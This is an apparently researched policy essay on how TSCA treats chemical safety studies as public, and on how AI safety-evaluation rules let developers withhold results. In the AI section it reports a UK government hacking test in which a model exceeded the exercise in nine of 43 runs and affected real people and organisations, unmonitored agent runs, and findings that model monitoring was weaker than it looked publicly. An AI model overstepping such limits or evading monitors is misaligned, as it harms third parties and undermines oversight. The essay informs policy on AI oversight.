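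Liskow also explained why the public needs the information. Readers judging a study's reliability should know whether the company behind it profits from the chemical. The company's name can also help them find the factories that make or use the chemical, and so the workers and neighbours who may be exposed. Product information can suggest how consumers come into contact with the chemical.

Edwards, writing for a unanimous panel of three judges, agreed with EPA. TSCA defines a study by what it examines, "any effect" of a chemical, and includes the underlying information. He concluded that the term covers the evaluation of those effects and the data behind it, including the methods, results and reasoning, but not everything printed in the same document. A marketing plan might help someone guess how people will use a chemical, but it is not part of an evaluation of, say, how many water fleas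 the chemical kills. On this reading, EPA had not created new exceptions to the exclusion, because the information on its list was never part of a study.

This is a good reading of the definition, but two of the supporting arguments are weaker. Edwards relied on subsection (b)(1), which keeps protected information protected when it is mixed with unprotected information. He reasoned that it would be superfluous if a study included the whole document, since the two limits already determine what stays protected within a study. But companies often attach studies to larger submissions, such as a premanufacture notice that also contains sales forecasts, and subsection (b)(1) would still be needed to protect information like those forecasts.

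Edwards also pointed out that since the early 1980s EPA had not counted company names and financial statistics as part of a study. Congress rewrote TSCA in 2016 without substantively changing the exclusion, and he took this as a sign that it accepted EPA's approach. But the Senate committee wrote in its 2015 report on the bill that keeping the provision did not signal that it agreed or disagreed with EPA's interpretation. Senators had argued about the provision's scope without settling it.

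The court accepted that the missing information might be useful, but held that this didn't make it part of a study. Liskow's point about bias therefore fails as an argument about what the definition means, but it is still a good reason for Congress to amend the definition.

The ruling will probably last. Earlier in 2024, the Supreme Court had told judges to decide for themselves what a statute means instead of deferring to an agency's reasonable interpretation, so Edwards held that EPA's definition reflected "the best reading of the statute". A future EPA that wanted to make whole documents public would have to overcome that holding, and showing that its own reading was also reasonable would not be enough.

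### Names claimed before a chemical is sold

A company that submits a premanufacture notice can claim the new chemical's name as confidential without giving reasons, and EPA does not routinely review the claim. The claim also covers the name in any attached studies. Under EPA's older rules, the company had to make the claim again, with reasons, once it brought the chemical to market. EPA dropped that requirement in 2023.

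The company must still notify EPA within 30 days of starting to manufacture the chemical, and in that second notice it must justify any claim to keep the chemical's name confidential. But the second notice contains no health studies. The confidentiality claims attached to the earlier studies stay in place, and EPA does not have to review those claims.

Liskow argued that this turned a temporary exemption into a permanent one. TSCA exempts seven kinds of information from substantiation, and the exemption for chemical names begins with the words "prior to the date on which a chemical substance is first offered". The other six have no such phrase. She took it to mean that when sales began, a company had to justify keeping the name secret and EPA had to review that claim. She added that EPA's approach would hide the names in studies submitted for hundreds of new chemicals each year.

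According to Edwards, the phrase describes which claims are exempt, not how long the exemption lasts. The Act simply provides that these claims "shall not be subject to substantiation requirements". Another subsection lists the events after which EPA must or may require a company to justify an old claim, and the first sale is not among them. EPA had also pointed out that it must normally decide a claim within 90 days of receiving it. It could not meet that deadline if the review had to wait until the company began selling the chemical, perhaps years later.

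The wording is ambiguous, but the list of events favours EPA. Liskow answered the deadline argument by suggesting that the 90 days could start when the company renewed its claim.

She also made a practical argument that the opinion did not address. When EPA reviews a notice that a company has begun manufacturing a chemical, it asks whether the company would suffer if competitors learned that the chemical was in US commerce. When it reviews a study, it should ask whether the chemical's name discloses a process or the proportions of a mixture. A name might deserve protection in the notice but not in the study, so EPA needs to review each claim separately. EPA objected that the Environmental Defense Fund had not raised this point during the rulemaking.

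Anyone can still force a review by filing a FOIA request for the study. EPA must then ask the company to renew and justify its confidentiality claim. For example, a factory worker who develops a rash might find a study of a "substituted aromatic amine" on EPA's website. She can request the full version, and EPA must consider whether the chemical's name is confidential. But she first has to suspect that this study, among the many with vague titles, is about the chemical she handles.

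EPA told the court that the unique identifiers it assigns to confidential chemicals would help people connect studies with other documents. The identifiers can do this only if EPA assigns them promptly, and Denison had found in 2019 that many were missing.

### May publish or must publish

In several of its old rules, EPA had committed to disclosure. For example, it wrote that a study submitted without a confidentiality claim "will be placed in an open file available to the public". The 2023 rule provides only that EPA "may" make such information public.

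Liskow argued that TSCA made disclosure compulsory. When EPA rejects a confidentiality claim, it generally has to notify the company and wait 30 days before releasing the information. She thought these steps would make no sense if EPA could then keep the information from the public anyway. She also quoted a 2016 statement by Democratic senators, who expected EPA to continue publishing unprotected information "as expeditiously as possible".

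Edwards rejected the argument because TSCA contains only specific duties to publish, such as the duty to publish chemical identities that no valid claim protects. The history of the 2016 Act supports him. An early version of the Senate bill provided that information ineligible for protection "shall be disclosed", and Congress left those words out of the final law. The senators' statement shows what they expected EPA to do, but it does not create a legal duty.

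EPA said it wanted to choose when to release information, "particularly when there is little or no evident demand", and added that disclosure on request was not in doubt. The court accepted this explanation, so EPA can let its public database fall behind again, as it did between 2019 and 2022, except where another provision requires publication. People who know what to ask for can still request the information under FOIA.

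The Environmental Defense Fund also objected to the rule's wording that EPA "may deny" a claim if the company fails to correct a defect within ten days. The court read this wording as allowing EPA to use the rest of its 90 days to reconsider whether the claim is defective, but not to approve a defective claim.

A memo for a House hearing in January 2026 described section 14 as requiring publication, although the court had not read it that way. Other parts of TSCA do require EPA to make some studies public. Both chambers of Congress had drafts to amend TSCA in 2026. Congress would need to add an explicit publication duty to section 14 to make the memo's description accurate.

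### Secrets that a customer could give away

The industry groups won their case on an issue that concerns EPA's chemical inventory more than studies. If a chemical's name is confidential, the public part of the inventory shows a generic name and an accession number, a random number that identifies the chemical without revealing what it is. The manufacturer knows the real name, but a customer who imports the chemical may know only the number.

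EPA requires some of these customers to file reports and lets them use the accession number. But under the 2023 rule, a customer also had to claim the underlying name as confidential and justify the claim. If the customer didn't, EPA could publish the name, even if the manufacturer had properly claimed it as confidential.

A manufacturer might spend years developing a brake fluid additive and persuade EPA to keep the additive's name secret. If an importer who never knew the name then reported a shipment by accession number and left the confidentiality section blank, EPA could have published the name.

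The inventory shows that somebody makes or imports a particular chemical in the United States. EPA defended the requirement by arguing that this fact is no longer confidential once one company reports the chemical and does not mind the public knowing. EPA had taken this position since at least 1985. It recognised that some companies might unknowingly give up the secrecy of a chemical's name, but preferred to solve that problem in the rules for particular reports.

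The court found the requirement unlawful. Once a manufacturer has made a valid claim, TSCA forbids EPA to disclose the name except in listed circumstances, and a customer's report by accession number is not one of them. Nor could the customer properly make the claim itself, because it would have to certify that competitors could not readily discover the name through reverse engineering, which is hard to do without knowing the name. Edwards added that some customers might want a supplier's secret to become public. EPA could not leave the problem to later rules, because its current rule already allowed unlawful disclosures.

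EPA's argument makes sense for a company that knows the chemical's name and chooses not to protect it, but it is much less convincing for a company that has only the accession number, since reporting that number reveals nothing new. The Environmental Defense Fund had permission to oppose the industry on this issue but chose not to file a brief. The court struck down the requirement only for companies that report by accession number without knowing the name, and left the rest of the rule in force.

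### A worked example

Harrow Coatings, an invented company, sells a floor sealant made of a solvent, a resin and a new curing agent. Harrow tests the sealant on rats, finds lung damage and sends the report to EPA as a substantial risk notice. The table sorts the report's contents. "Protected" means that Harrow can keep the information confidential if it makes a valid claim.

| Contents of the report | Result | What decides it |
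| --- | --- | --- |
| Harrow's name and address | Protected | EPA's 2023 rule puts them outside the study |
| The name of Harrow's own laboratory | Protected | The same rule, because the laboratory is part of the company |
| The sample code, HX-114 | Protected | The same rule, as an internal product code |
| The rats breathed the sealant for 90 days, at up to 800 milligrams per cubic metre of air | Public | Methods are part of the evaluation |
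| 9 of the 20 rats at the highest dose had inflamed lungs | Public | Results are part of the evaluation |
| The lung weight of each rat | Public | It is "underlying information" |
| The solvent is 2-butoxyethanol, a common industrial chemical | Public | Chemical identity is part of the study, and neither limit covers this name |
| The sealant is 62% solvent, 30% resin and 8% curing agent | Protected | The mixture limit |
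| The temperature and additive Harrow uses to purify the curing agent | Protected | The process limit |
| The exact name of the curing agent | Disputed | The process limit, if the name discloses how Harrow makes it |
| The highest dose included 64 milligrams of curing agent per cubic metre | Disputed | It is a test condition, but it can reveal a proportion |
| Harrow plans a version for children's furniture | Protected | The 2023 rule puts product development plans outside the study |
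| The study cost $640,000 | Protected | The same rule, as financial data |

The curing agent's name raises the old argument about what counts as disclosing a process. EPA would probably protect the name if it lists the two compounds that Harrow combines to make the agent. Under its 2010 policy, EPA would have released a name that only describes the finished molecule, but Harrow could cite the words about molecular structures that Congress added to the process limit in 2016. The appeals court didn't resolve the argument, and Edwards left those words out when he quoted the process limit.

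Because the sealant is already on sale, Harrow must justify its claim that the name is confidential, and EPA must review that claim. If Harrow had sent the same report earlier, with its premanufacture notice for the curing agent, the name could have stayed confidential without review until someone filed a FOIA request or another listed event occurred.

A reader who knows both the 64 milligrams of curing agent and the total dose of 800 milligrams can calculate that the sealant is 8% curing agent, a percentage that the mixture limit protects. EPA can therefore publish either figure, but not both. A toxicologist who suspects the curing agent would rather have the curing agent figure, while someone using the sealant would probably want the total dose. The mixture limit can thus remove safety data, although Congress meant it to protect recipes.

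The court's definition of a study leaves out the plan for children's furniture because, although parents would care about it, it adds nothing to what Harrow learned from the rats. A separate TSCA provision requires EPA to disclose protected information if it finds that people or the environment would otherwise face an unreasonable risk. EPA may not consider costs in deciding this. It normally gives the company 15 business days' notice, but no notice if the danger is imminent. EPA could use this provision to release the plan or the proportions, but only after finding such a risk.

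### PFAS reports that have not arrived

The largest current effort to collect information on a group of chemicals under TSCA concerns PFAS, a large family of fluorinated compounds often called "forever chemicals" because they break down slowly. In October 2023, EPA finalised a rule requiring any company that had made or imported PFAS since 2011 to report on them, including companies that imported finished products containing PFAS. According to the law firm Bergeson & Campbell, the reports must cover the chemicals' identities, uses, quantities, disposal, and effects on health and the environment, as well as workers' exposure to them.

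The court's decision on accession numbers matters for importers of finished products. A company that imports raincoats might know that the fabric has a PFAS coating without knowing which compound the coating contains. In its 2023 confidentiality rule, EPA named importers of finished products as typical of companies that lack this knowledge, and it was already considering how to deal with them in the PFAS rule. Since the ruling, an importer that has only an accession number cannot accidentally give away the coating maker's secret.

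The exclusion would apply to health studies that companies submit with these reports, subject to the two limits. But EPA has postponed the start of reporting from November 12, 2024 to July 2025, citing budget constraints, and later to April 2026. In November 2025, it proposed to exempt more companies from the rule, as described in Faegre Drinker's *EPA Extends PFAS Reporting Start Date Under TSCA Section 8(a)(7)*.

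With that proposal still undecided, EPA postponed the start of reporting again in April 2026. EPA's *Update on Reporting Deadline for TSCA PFAS Reporting Rule* (2026) set the new start at 60 days after the revised rule takes effect. Under the final text, reporting will begin on January 31, 2027 if that comes earlier. Companies then have six months to report, and small firms that only import finished products may get six more. The original requirements apply until EPA changes them, according to *EPA changes PFAS reporting date; anticipates changes in data reported in future* (2026), an article from the groundwater association NGWA. One change EPA was considering would exempt products with very small amounts of PFAS.

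Senate Democrats tried to undo the latest delay, but the Senate rejected their measure on August 5, with Susan Collins of Maine the only Republican to support it (Borst, 2026, *Senate blocks move to scrap new PFAS reporting deadline*). On December 3, the consultancy Sagentia (2026) still expected reporting to open in early 2027. If it opens on January 31, most reports will be due around the end of July, nearly four years after EPA finalised the rule.

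EPA has also postponed a rule on health and safety studies. On December 13, 2024, a week before the court's ruling, EPA ordered manufacturers and importers of 16 chemicals to submit lists and copies of certain unpublished studies. EPA wanted the studies for its work on existing chemicals, including risk evaluations. The first deadline was March 2025. EPA extended it that month, and EPA's *Reporting Deadline Extension for the Health and Safety Data Reporting Rule* (2026) added another year. The new deadline is May 2027, according to Beveridge & Diamond.

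These delays limit the exclusion's practical effect, though not its legal force. Until EPA receives a study, the company can keep it in its own files, and the public cannot obtain it through section 14 or a FOIA request.

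## 2023 to 2026: what AI developers must publish about safety tests, and what they may withhold

Under TSCA, a chemical company generally can't keep a toxicity study secret once EPA has it. AI developers can withhold much more about their safety tests. California requires the largest developers to publish summaries of their tests for catastrophic risks, and New York will do the same from January 2027, but both states let developers black out information to protect their trade secrets. The European Union collects fuller reports than either state but keeps them confidential. The US government refuses to publish its framework for testing new models.

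### Forty-three runs of a hacking test

An AI safety evaluation is a test or analysis of whether an AI model can cause, or tends to cause, serious harm. Some evaluations measure ability, for example whether a model could help an amateur make a biological weapon. Others look at behaviour, such as whether a model deceives its users or tries to escape their control.

In 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the hacking skills of Claude Mythos 5, a model from the AI company Anthropic. The model had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. AISI deliberately gave it internet access, and it ran without the safeguards against hacking that Anthropic puts on its generally available models. The most worrying result, reported in Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), was that in nine of 43 runs the model went beyond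 the exercise and took actions that affected real people and organisations.

"Nine runs out of 43" is a bit like a tumour count. To judge it, a reader also needs the instructions the model received and the transcripts, which record each step the model took. AISI published a report on the incident on August 4. Anthropic published its own analysis in October, which examines one transcript at length and then the other eight.

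### System cards and risk reports

Developers usually publish their test results in a system card, a document that accompanies a new model and describes its abilities, its dangers and the tests used to assess them. OpenAI published one for GPT-4 in March 2023. In the accompanying technical report, the company withheld the model's size, training data and training method, citing competition and safety. Congress made a similar distinction in TSCA between a chemical's effects and the process for making it, but OpenAI decided for itself what to withhold and could change that decision.

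In July 2023, seven companies promised the White House that they would publish reports on significant new models, including the safety evaluations they had done. The promise had no legal force. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 but did not publish the model card until about three weeks later.

Some developers also publish risk reports, which cover a company's models as a group and argue that the overall danger is acceptable. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) is 186 pages long and covers three dangers: misalignment (roughly, models acting against their developers' intentions), the automation of AI research, and chemical and biological weapons. Its table of contents lists sections on the limitations of the company's argument, on how the company monitors its own use of its models, and on unreleased models. Another section is Claude's own review of the misalignment assessment.

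Much of this goes beyond what the law requires. *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary by Mowshowitz, a blogger who often criticises Anthropic, makes this point about the company's disclosures. They include an occasion when AI agents with access to sensitive resources ran without monitoring or restrictions, which a company that only wanted to look good would probably have left out. But because Anthropic can choose what to include, a reader can't infer much from what is missing.

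### California's SB 53

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 on September 29, 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. The legislature wanted to "create more transparency" but accepted that safety would also depend on the developers (California Legislature, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). The law applies to companies that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations. Its main duties apply only to those with annual revenue above $500 million, which it calls large frontier developers.

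SB 53 covers a much narrower set of harms than TSCA, whose definition of a study includes "any effect" on health or the environment. The California law is about catastrophic risk, which is roughly the risk that a model contributes to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must also be one of the kinds the law lists, such as a cyberattack that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight. A test of whether a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice would usually fall outside the law.

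Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains that a large developer must publish a framework describing how it identifies and reduces catastrophic risks. With each new or substantially modified frontier model, it must also publish a transparency report that summarises its assessments of catastrophic risk and their results, and states how far outside evaluators were involved. A system card with this information is enough, according to the law firm ZwillGen.

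Developers are required to publish only summaries of their safety tests, so they can withhold the transcripts and other underlying data. In the Pigment Violet 29 case, EPA at first published only the manufacturers' summaries of 24 studies, and it later rejected two of the studies on the basis of the full reports. Readers of a system card are in much the same position as readers of those summaries.

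The law also covers only assessments that a developer carries out under its own framework, so a developer with a narrow framework has less to summarise. People have already argued over Anthropic's "frontier compliance framework", which is separate from its main safety policy. Nathan Calvin, an advocate of AI regulation, called the framework weaker than that policy and complained that it contained no binding provisions on models used inside the company. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended the framework as necessary for flexibility and said Anthropic had argued for a stronger SB 53 than the one that passed.

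His defence is partly convincing, because SB 53 requires a large developer to follow the framework it publishes, so every ambitious promise creates a legal risk. But that risk also gives developers a reason to promise less, and the public then has a right to fewer results.

Developers send some information only to the state. Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53* (2025) distinguishes the public reports from the risk assessments that large developers send to the California Office of Emergency Services. These assessments cover models that a company uses internally, which may be more capable than any model on sale. The developer sends a summary of them every three months unless it sets another reasonable schedule.

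Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the same office within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Officials may pass the reports to the legislature, the governor or other agencies. Before doing so, they must consider the developer's trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety and national security (Goodwin, 2025). SB 53 exempts the incident reports and the internal-use assessments from the state's public records law. From 2027 the office will publish an annual report on incidents, using only anonymised and combined information.

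These incident reports are the closest thing in the law to TSCA's substantial risk notices. Anyone can use FOIA to request the health findings in a chemical company's notice, but California exempts AI developers' incident reports from its public records law.

### Who holds the black pen

SB 53 lets a developer redact its published documents where this is "necessary" to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. The developer decides what is necessary, without having to ask permission or send the original text to the state. It must describe the character of each redaction and justify it, as far as the reason for redacting allows, and keep the original text for five years.

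Developers may therefore remove a safety finding on trade secret grounds, the reverse of TSCA's rule. A developer would have to argue that the finding is a trade secret, and that argument has some support because the Supreme Court accepted in *Monsanto* that safety data could be trade secrets under state law.

The word "necessary" limits what a developer may redact. The developer must publish a summary of its results, and a summary with every result blacked out would hardly satisfy the law. California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation by a large developer, and the law prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. It also protects certain employees who report serious dangers, and who may be the most likely to know when a redaction hides something important.

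Still, nobody outside the company routinely compares the two versions. EPA at least received the full chemical studies, and companies usually backed down when it challenged their confidentiality claims. California could do something similar only if its officials first obtained the originals.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act) is similar to California's law. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on March 27, 2026, and that it takes effect on January 1, 2027. Large developers will have to publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments and the results. As in California, a system card can serve as the transparency report if it contains the required information, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. The law firm Davis Polk writes that large developers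 will also send the regulator summaries of the risks from internal use every three months, unless the regulator agrees to another schedule.

New York allows redactions on the same grounds as California, including trade secrets, and also requires developers to keep the original for five years. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) adds that developers must report safety incidents within 72 hours of determining that one has occurred. The main difference is that New York is creating an office within its Department of Financial Services with the power to make rules. That office might eventually specify what counts as an adequate reason for a redaction, which California has left to developers and, in the end, the courts.

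### The European Union

The EU's AI Act requires companies that offer general-purpose models to publish a summary of the content they used for training, but not the results of safety tests. They must keep technical documentation, including evaluation results, and give it to the European Commission's AI Office on request. For the most powerful models, which the Act describes as posing "systemic risk", companies must also carry out evaluations, reduce the risks they find and report serious incidents to the AI Office.

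Article 78 of the EU AI Act requires the authorities to protect confidential business information and trade secrets that they obtain in applying the Act. It has no exclusion for safety studies like the one in TSCA. Anyone can request documents from the Commission under the EU's general access law, but the Commission can refuse if disclosure would undermine commercial interests, unless there is an overriding public interest in disclosure. Someone seeking a safety evaluation could use that exception, but would have to show an overriding public interest in each case.

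A voluntary code of practice from July 2025 sets out the details. Meta declined to sign it, but companies that follow it can use it to show that they comply with the Act. Before a signatory puts a systemic-risk model on the market, it normally gives the AI Office a model report with its test results and its reasons for considering the risk acceptable. The signatory can redact this copy only if national security law requires it.

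The public gets much less. Signatories promise to publish a summary of the model report only "if and insofar as is necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks. They can remove details that would weaken their safety measures if published, and "sensitive commercial information", which seems broader than trade secrets. The summary must still include a high-level description of the results.

The European system has one advantage over California's. The AI Office has the nearly complete report and can compare it with the published summary. Under the Act's timetable, the Commission gained the power to enforce these duties in August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But the Commission's task is to check whether the company has managed the risk, and an official who thinks a redaction is excessive has no clear duty to tell the public.

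| Rules | What the public can get | Who removes the secrets | Who has the full version |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TSCA | The study and its underlying data, if EPA publishes them or someone asks | The company makes claims, and EPA can reject them | EPA |
| California's SB 53 | Summaries of assessments and results | The developer | The developer |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Summaries of assessments and results | The developer | The developer |
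| EU code of practice | A summary, where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk | The developer | The developer and the AI Office |

### Test results in federal files

In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that called for a voluntary framework under which companies would give the government access to their most advanced models up to 30 days before release. The White House said it had finished the framework by the August 1 deadline. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the White House would not disclose the framework's contents, who had seen it or when companies would start using it.

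Protect Democracy, a nonprofit group, filed a FOIA request on August 7 and then sued, according to *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026). In September the government released 132 pages. These revealed the secret US AI evaluation framework only "very partly", according to *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026). The group then narrowed its request to four kinds of record, including the framework, the terms companies received for taking part in a related clearinghouse, and the legal authority for both programmes.

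On October 30 the government answered that it would release none of the 30 records it had found. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that the government refused despite a September agreement with the group. According to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026), the government's list of the withheld records shows that the framework is seven pages long and dated July 31.

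The government withheld the framework under FOIA's exemptions 1, 3 and 5, which cover classified information, information that another statute protects, and internal deliberations or legally privileged material. It did not use exemption 4, so a rule modelled on TSCA's exclusion would not have required it to release the framework.

Exemption 4 matters more for the test results. If a developer gives an agency an evaluation that it has always kept private, and the agency promises confidentiality, the exemption will probably cover the evaluation under the standard the Supreme Court set in 2019. Agencies are likely to make such promises under a voluntary framework, because companies can ask for confidentiality as a condition of taking part.

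Exemption 4 is harder to apply when government staff run the test themselves, because it covers only information that an agency obtained from someone outside the government. An agency could still withhold passages that reveal what the company had told it about the model. It could also classify results that might help someone build a weapon and withhold them under exemption 1.

Federal legislation could replace some of the state rules. Anthropic shared a draft bill with Congress, and the draft had leaked by late October 2026. Mowshowitz describes it as a variation on the proposed FRONTIER Act, stronger in some ways and weaker in others. He writes that it would have displaced a good deal of state law. That could have included California's and New York's publication requirements.

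A federal law could also give officials more access to developers' tests, but that access alone would not make the results public. Agencies could still use Exemption 4 to withhold results that companies supply, unless Congress made the exemption inapplicable, as it did in TSCA.

### What METR saw

METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, tests AI models and reviews developers' claims about them. It has read both the public and the private version of a company's safety report several times, so its reviews are some of the best evidence on how much redactions matter.

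Early reviews of redactions were fairly reassuring. METR (2025) reviewed an Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by its models and concluded that the redactions were justified on balance. For a later report, on the model Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) received a version that included five passages Anthropic had removed from the public one. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered the risk from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, stated that no redacted information was important to its conclusions except where the report noted otherwise.

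The review of Anthropic's August 2026 report was less favourable. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) read the report's internal version for *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment low. But they thought the risk was low mainly because the models were not yet capable enough, rather than because of the company's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

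The internal version of the report contained examples that Anthropic had left out of the public one. After reading them, the reviewers thought the company's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

Anthropic may have removed the examples for safety reasons rather than to protect its reputation. A detailed account of how monitoring failed could help a person, or a model later trained on the text, evade monitoring. SB 53 allows redactions for cybersecurity and public safety, and a rule like TSCA's might need to allow them too. But even a justified redaction can leave readers with the wrong impression of the risk.

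Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it, but did neither. METR made small changes after receiving the company's comments, but none altered a conclusion. The public learned of the problem because Anthropic let an outside group see the examples and publish its assessment of them, though no law required the company to do either.

On October 15 Anthropic announced wider access for METR. Six METR staff could use internal tools and systems almost as freely as the company's own risk team. Anthropic could not veto publication of their risk analysis, but it kept the right to redact non-public information.

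The next assessment, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. It states that Anthropic, which had the right to make redactions, removed most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, disclose that material had been redacted, and say whether its findings depended on that material.

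Anthropic's reason is better than the usual complaint about competitors. If the danger is that AI research moves too fast, publishing methods that speed it up could increase the danger. The safety finding is also harder to separate from the secret here than in most chemical studies. A chemical company can report how many rats developed tumours without revealing anything about its catalyst, but a laboratory that publishes detailed evidence of how much AI speeds up its work may well reveal how it uses AI.

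That argument is weaker for the overall estimate of the speed-up. Anthropic's public report said AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that the private version was less certain. Its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but still considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

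The difference matters because METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concluded that the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold, although METR agreed that the catastrophic risk was low. The public wording was consistent with the central estimate but left out how close that estimate was to two and how unsure the company was. Anthropic could have published both facts without explaining how it had made its research faster.

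## What the rule would have to say for AI safety evaluations, clause by clause

Nobody appears to have proposed applying TSCA's exclusion for safety studies to AI. A few legislators and scholars would stop developers from treating some safety information as a trade secret, while others would give such information more protection. The clause-by-clause version below borrows from these proposals, but it is an original analysis, and no legislature has considered its wording.

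### Proposals that come close

The closest proposal is in *New AI Transparency Rules Have a Trade Secrets Problem* (2025). Hattingh, a doctoral candidate at Yale Law School, criticised bills in California and three other states for letting developers redact whatever they considered necessary to protect their trade secrets. He proposed removing this right where the public needs the information to be reasonably informed about catastrophic risks or how the developer manages them. Developers would also send their redactions to the state's attorney general, who could contest them. As a precedent, he cited California's Public Resources Code, which already exempts certain "health and safety data" from trade secrecy. California's governor signed SB 53 two weeks after the proposal appeared, without either change.

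TSCA opens health and safety studies as a class, so a company that wants to hide part of a tumour study has to find an exception that fits. Hattingh's test would instead require someone to decide, for each secret, whether the public needs it, and the developer would decide first. He prefers a general principle because it is hard to know in advance which information will matter for safety. That is a fair point about a young field, but EPA accepted thousands of confidentiality claims without reading them, which suggests that test results, at least, should be open as a class.

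The nearest bill in Congress is the *AI Foundation Model Transparency Act of 2026*, which Representative Don Beyer and two colleagues introduced in March. It would have the Federal Trade Commission require developers of the most widely used or powerful models to publish, among other things, how the models performed on public or industry-standard benchmarks (shared sets of test tasks). Developers could redact information to protect security or public safety or to comply with federal law, but they would have no general right to redact trade secrets. Bloomberg Government's *AI Transparency Requirements Emerge as Congress Crafts Framework* quotes Beyer as saying that he did not want companies "giving away their secret sauce" but wanted some insight into how they train and test their models. Congress made much the same distinction in 1976, though TSCA also makes the data behind the results public.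 In November, Beyer and one of his co-sponsors joined Representative Maloy to publish an outline of a broader bill (*Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

Senator Cynthia Lummis's *RISE Act of 2025* would give developers immunity from some lawsuits over errors that occur when professionals, such as doctors, use their products. In return, developers would publish a description of each product's evaluations and risks, along with the standing instructions that shape its behaviour. They could redact the instructions only to protect trade secrets "unrelated to the safety" of the product. This limit is close to the idea behind TSCA's exclusion, but it applies to the instructions rather than to test results, and developers that don't want the immunity would not have to publish anything.

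The July 2026 text of the *FRONTIER Act* would allow more secrecy. Developers could redact trade secrets from their public reports but would have to send the Commerce Department the full versions. The very largest developers would also have to hire licensed outside assessors. Federal and state officials could ask the department to review redactions in the assessors' reports, but the bill exempts the reports and supporting materials from FOIA, so members of the public could not obtain the full versions by requesting them. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (2024), a plan for developers to warn the government about dangerous abilities, also recommends using FOIA's exemption 4 to protect any trade secrets in the results they share, so that the risk of leaks doesn't deter companies from sharing.

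Some legal scholars make a broader case for disclosure. Kapczynski (2022), in *The Public History of Trade Secrets*, argues that governments can require companies to disclose secrets as a condition of selling a product, whenever the information helps people understand the product. Her examples include secret data on the risks of consumer goods. Kilic (2024), in *Into Uncharted Waters*, wants public interest exceptions to trade secret law, particularly for AI.

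Drug regulation is another possible model, but it is a weaker precedent than TSCA for making the underlying data public. *AI Governance through Markets* (2025) recommends it because drug companies disclose their trial methods while protecting their formulations. However, according to *AI Model Registries* (2024), the US Food and Drug Administration's public database of approved drugs leaves out clinical trial data. Kapczynski and other experts spent more than four years in litigation over one controversial drug and still had not obtained its full safety data.

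### A duty to submit comes first

TSCA's exclusion of health and safety studies from confidentiality protection applies only to information EPA has obtained. An equivalent rule for AI would make very little public today, because US agencies receive few full evaluations. California gets summaries of some internal assessments, and the federal testing framework is voluntary, so a developer that feared publication could decline to participate. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists developers' results on internal evaluations among the information that outsiders often lack.

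The rule would therefore need duties like the four in TSCA. Developers would have to submit their evaluations before releasing a model, hand over older ones on request, and report immediately if a test revealed a serious danger. The agency would also need the power to order a particular test, as EPA can under section 4.

Copying TSCA's definition of a study word for word would cause trouble because it covers "any study of any effect". A feeding study in rats takes months, but a developer can run thousands of automated tests on successive versions of a model in a day, and the agency would struggle to find the important ones. If developers had to submit only the evaluations they relied on, however, they could run a test ten times with different settings and rely on the most reassuring result. A workable duty would cover every evaluation that influenced a decision to release or use a model,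 plus any other that pointed to a greater danger than those did.

Another option is to have someone other than the developer do the testing. Tech Policy Press' *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* proposes laboratories that would test systems before and after release and publish both their methods and their results. These laboratories would have little reason to hide bad results, but they would need full access to the models. Developers often refuse to give outsiders that access, so a law would still have to compel it. Some of the most important tests also happen inside the company before anyone outside knows the model exists.

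The rule should also require evaluations to be published, whereas TSCA's exclusion only permits publication. Few companies train the most powerful models, so posting their evaluations would be a much smaller job than posting thousands of chemical filings. In case an evaluation isn't published, the rule should, like TSCA, stop the agency from using exemption 4 to refuse a FOIA request for it.

The central clause might read:

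> Trade secret protection does not cover a safety evaluation that a developer submits under this Act, or information from it, once the developer has released the model or uses it in its own operations. The agency shall publish the evaluation, except for information that would disclose how to train or build the model, give substantial help to someone trying to cause serious harm, or spoil a test that is still in use.

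### What belongs to the evaluation

For an AI evaluation, TSCA's "underlying information" would be the instructions the model received, the transcripts, the scores and the scoring rules. It would also include the test conditions, such as which tools the model had, whether its safeguards were on and how many attempts it got.

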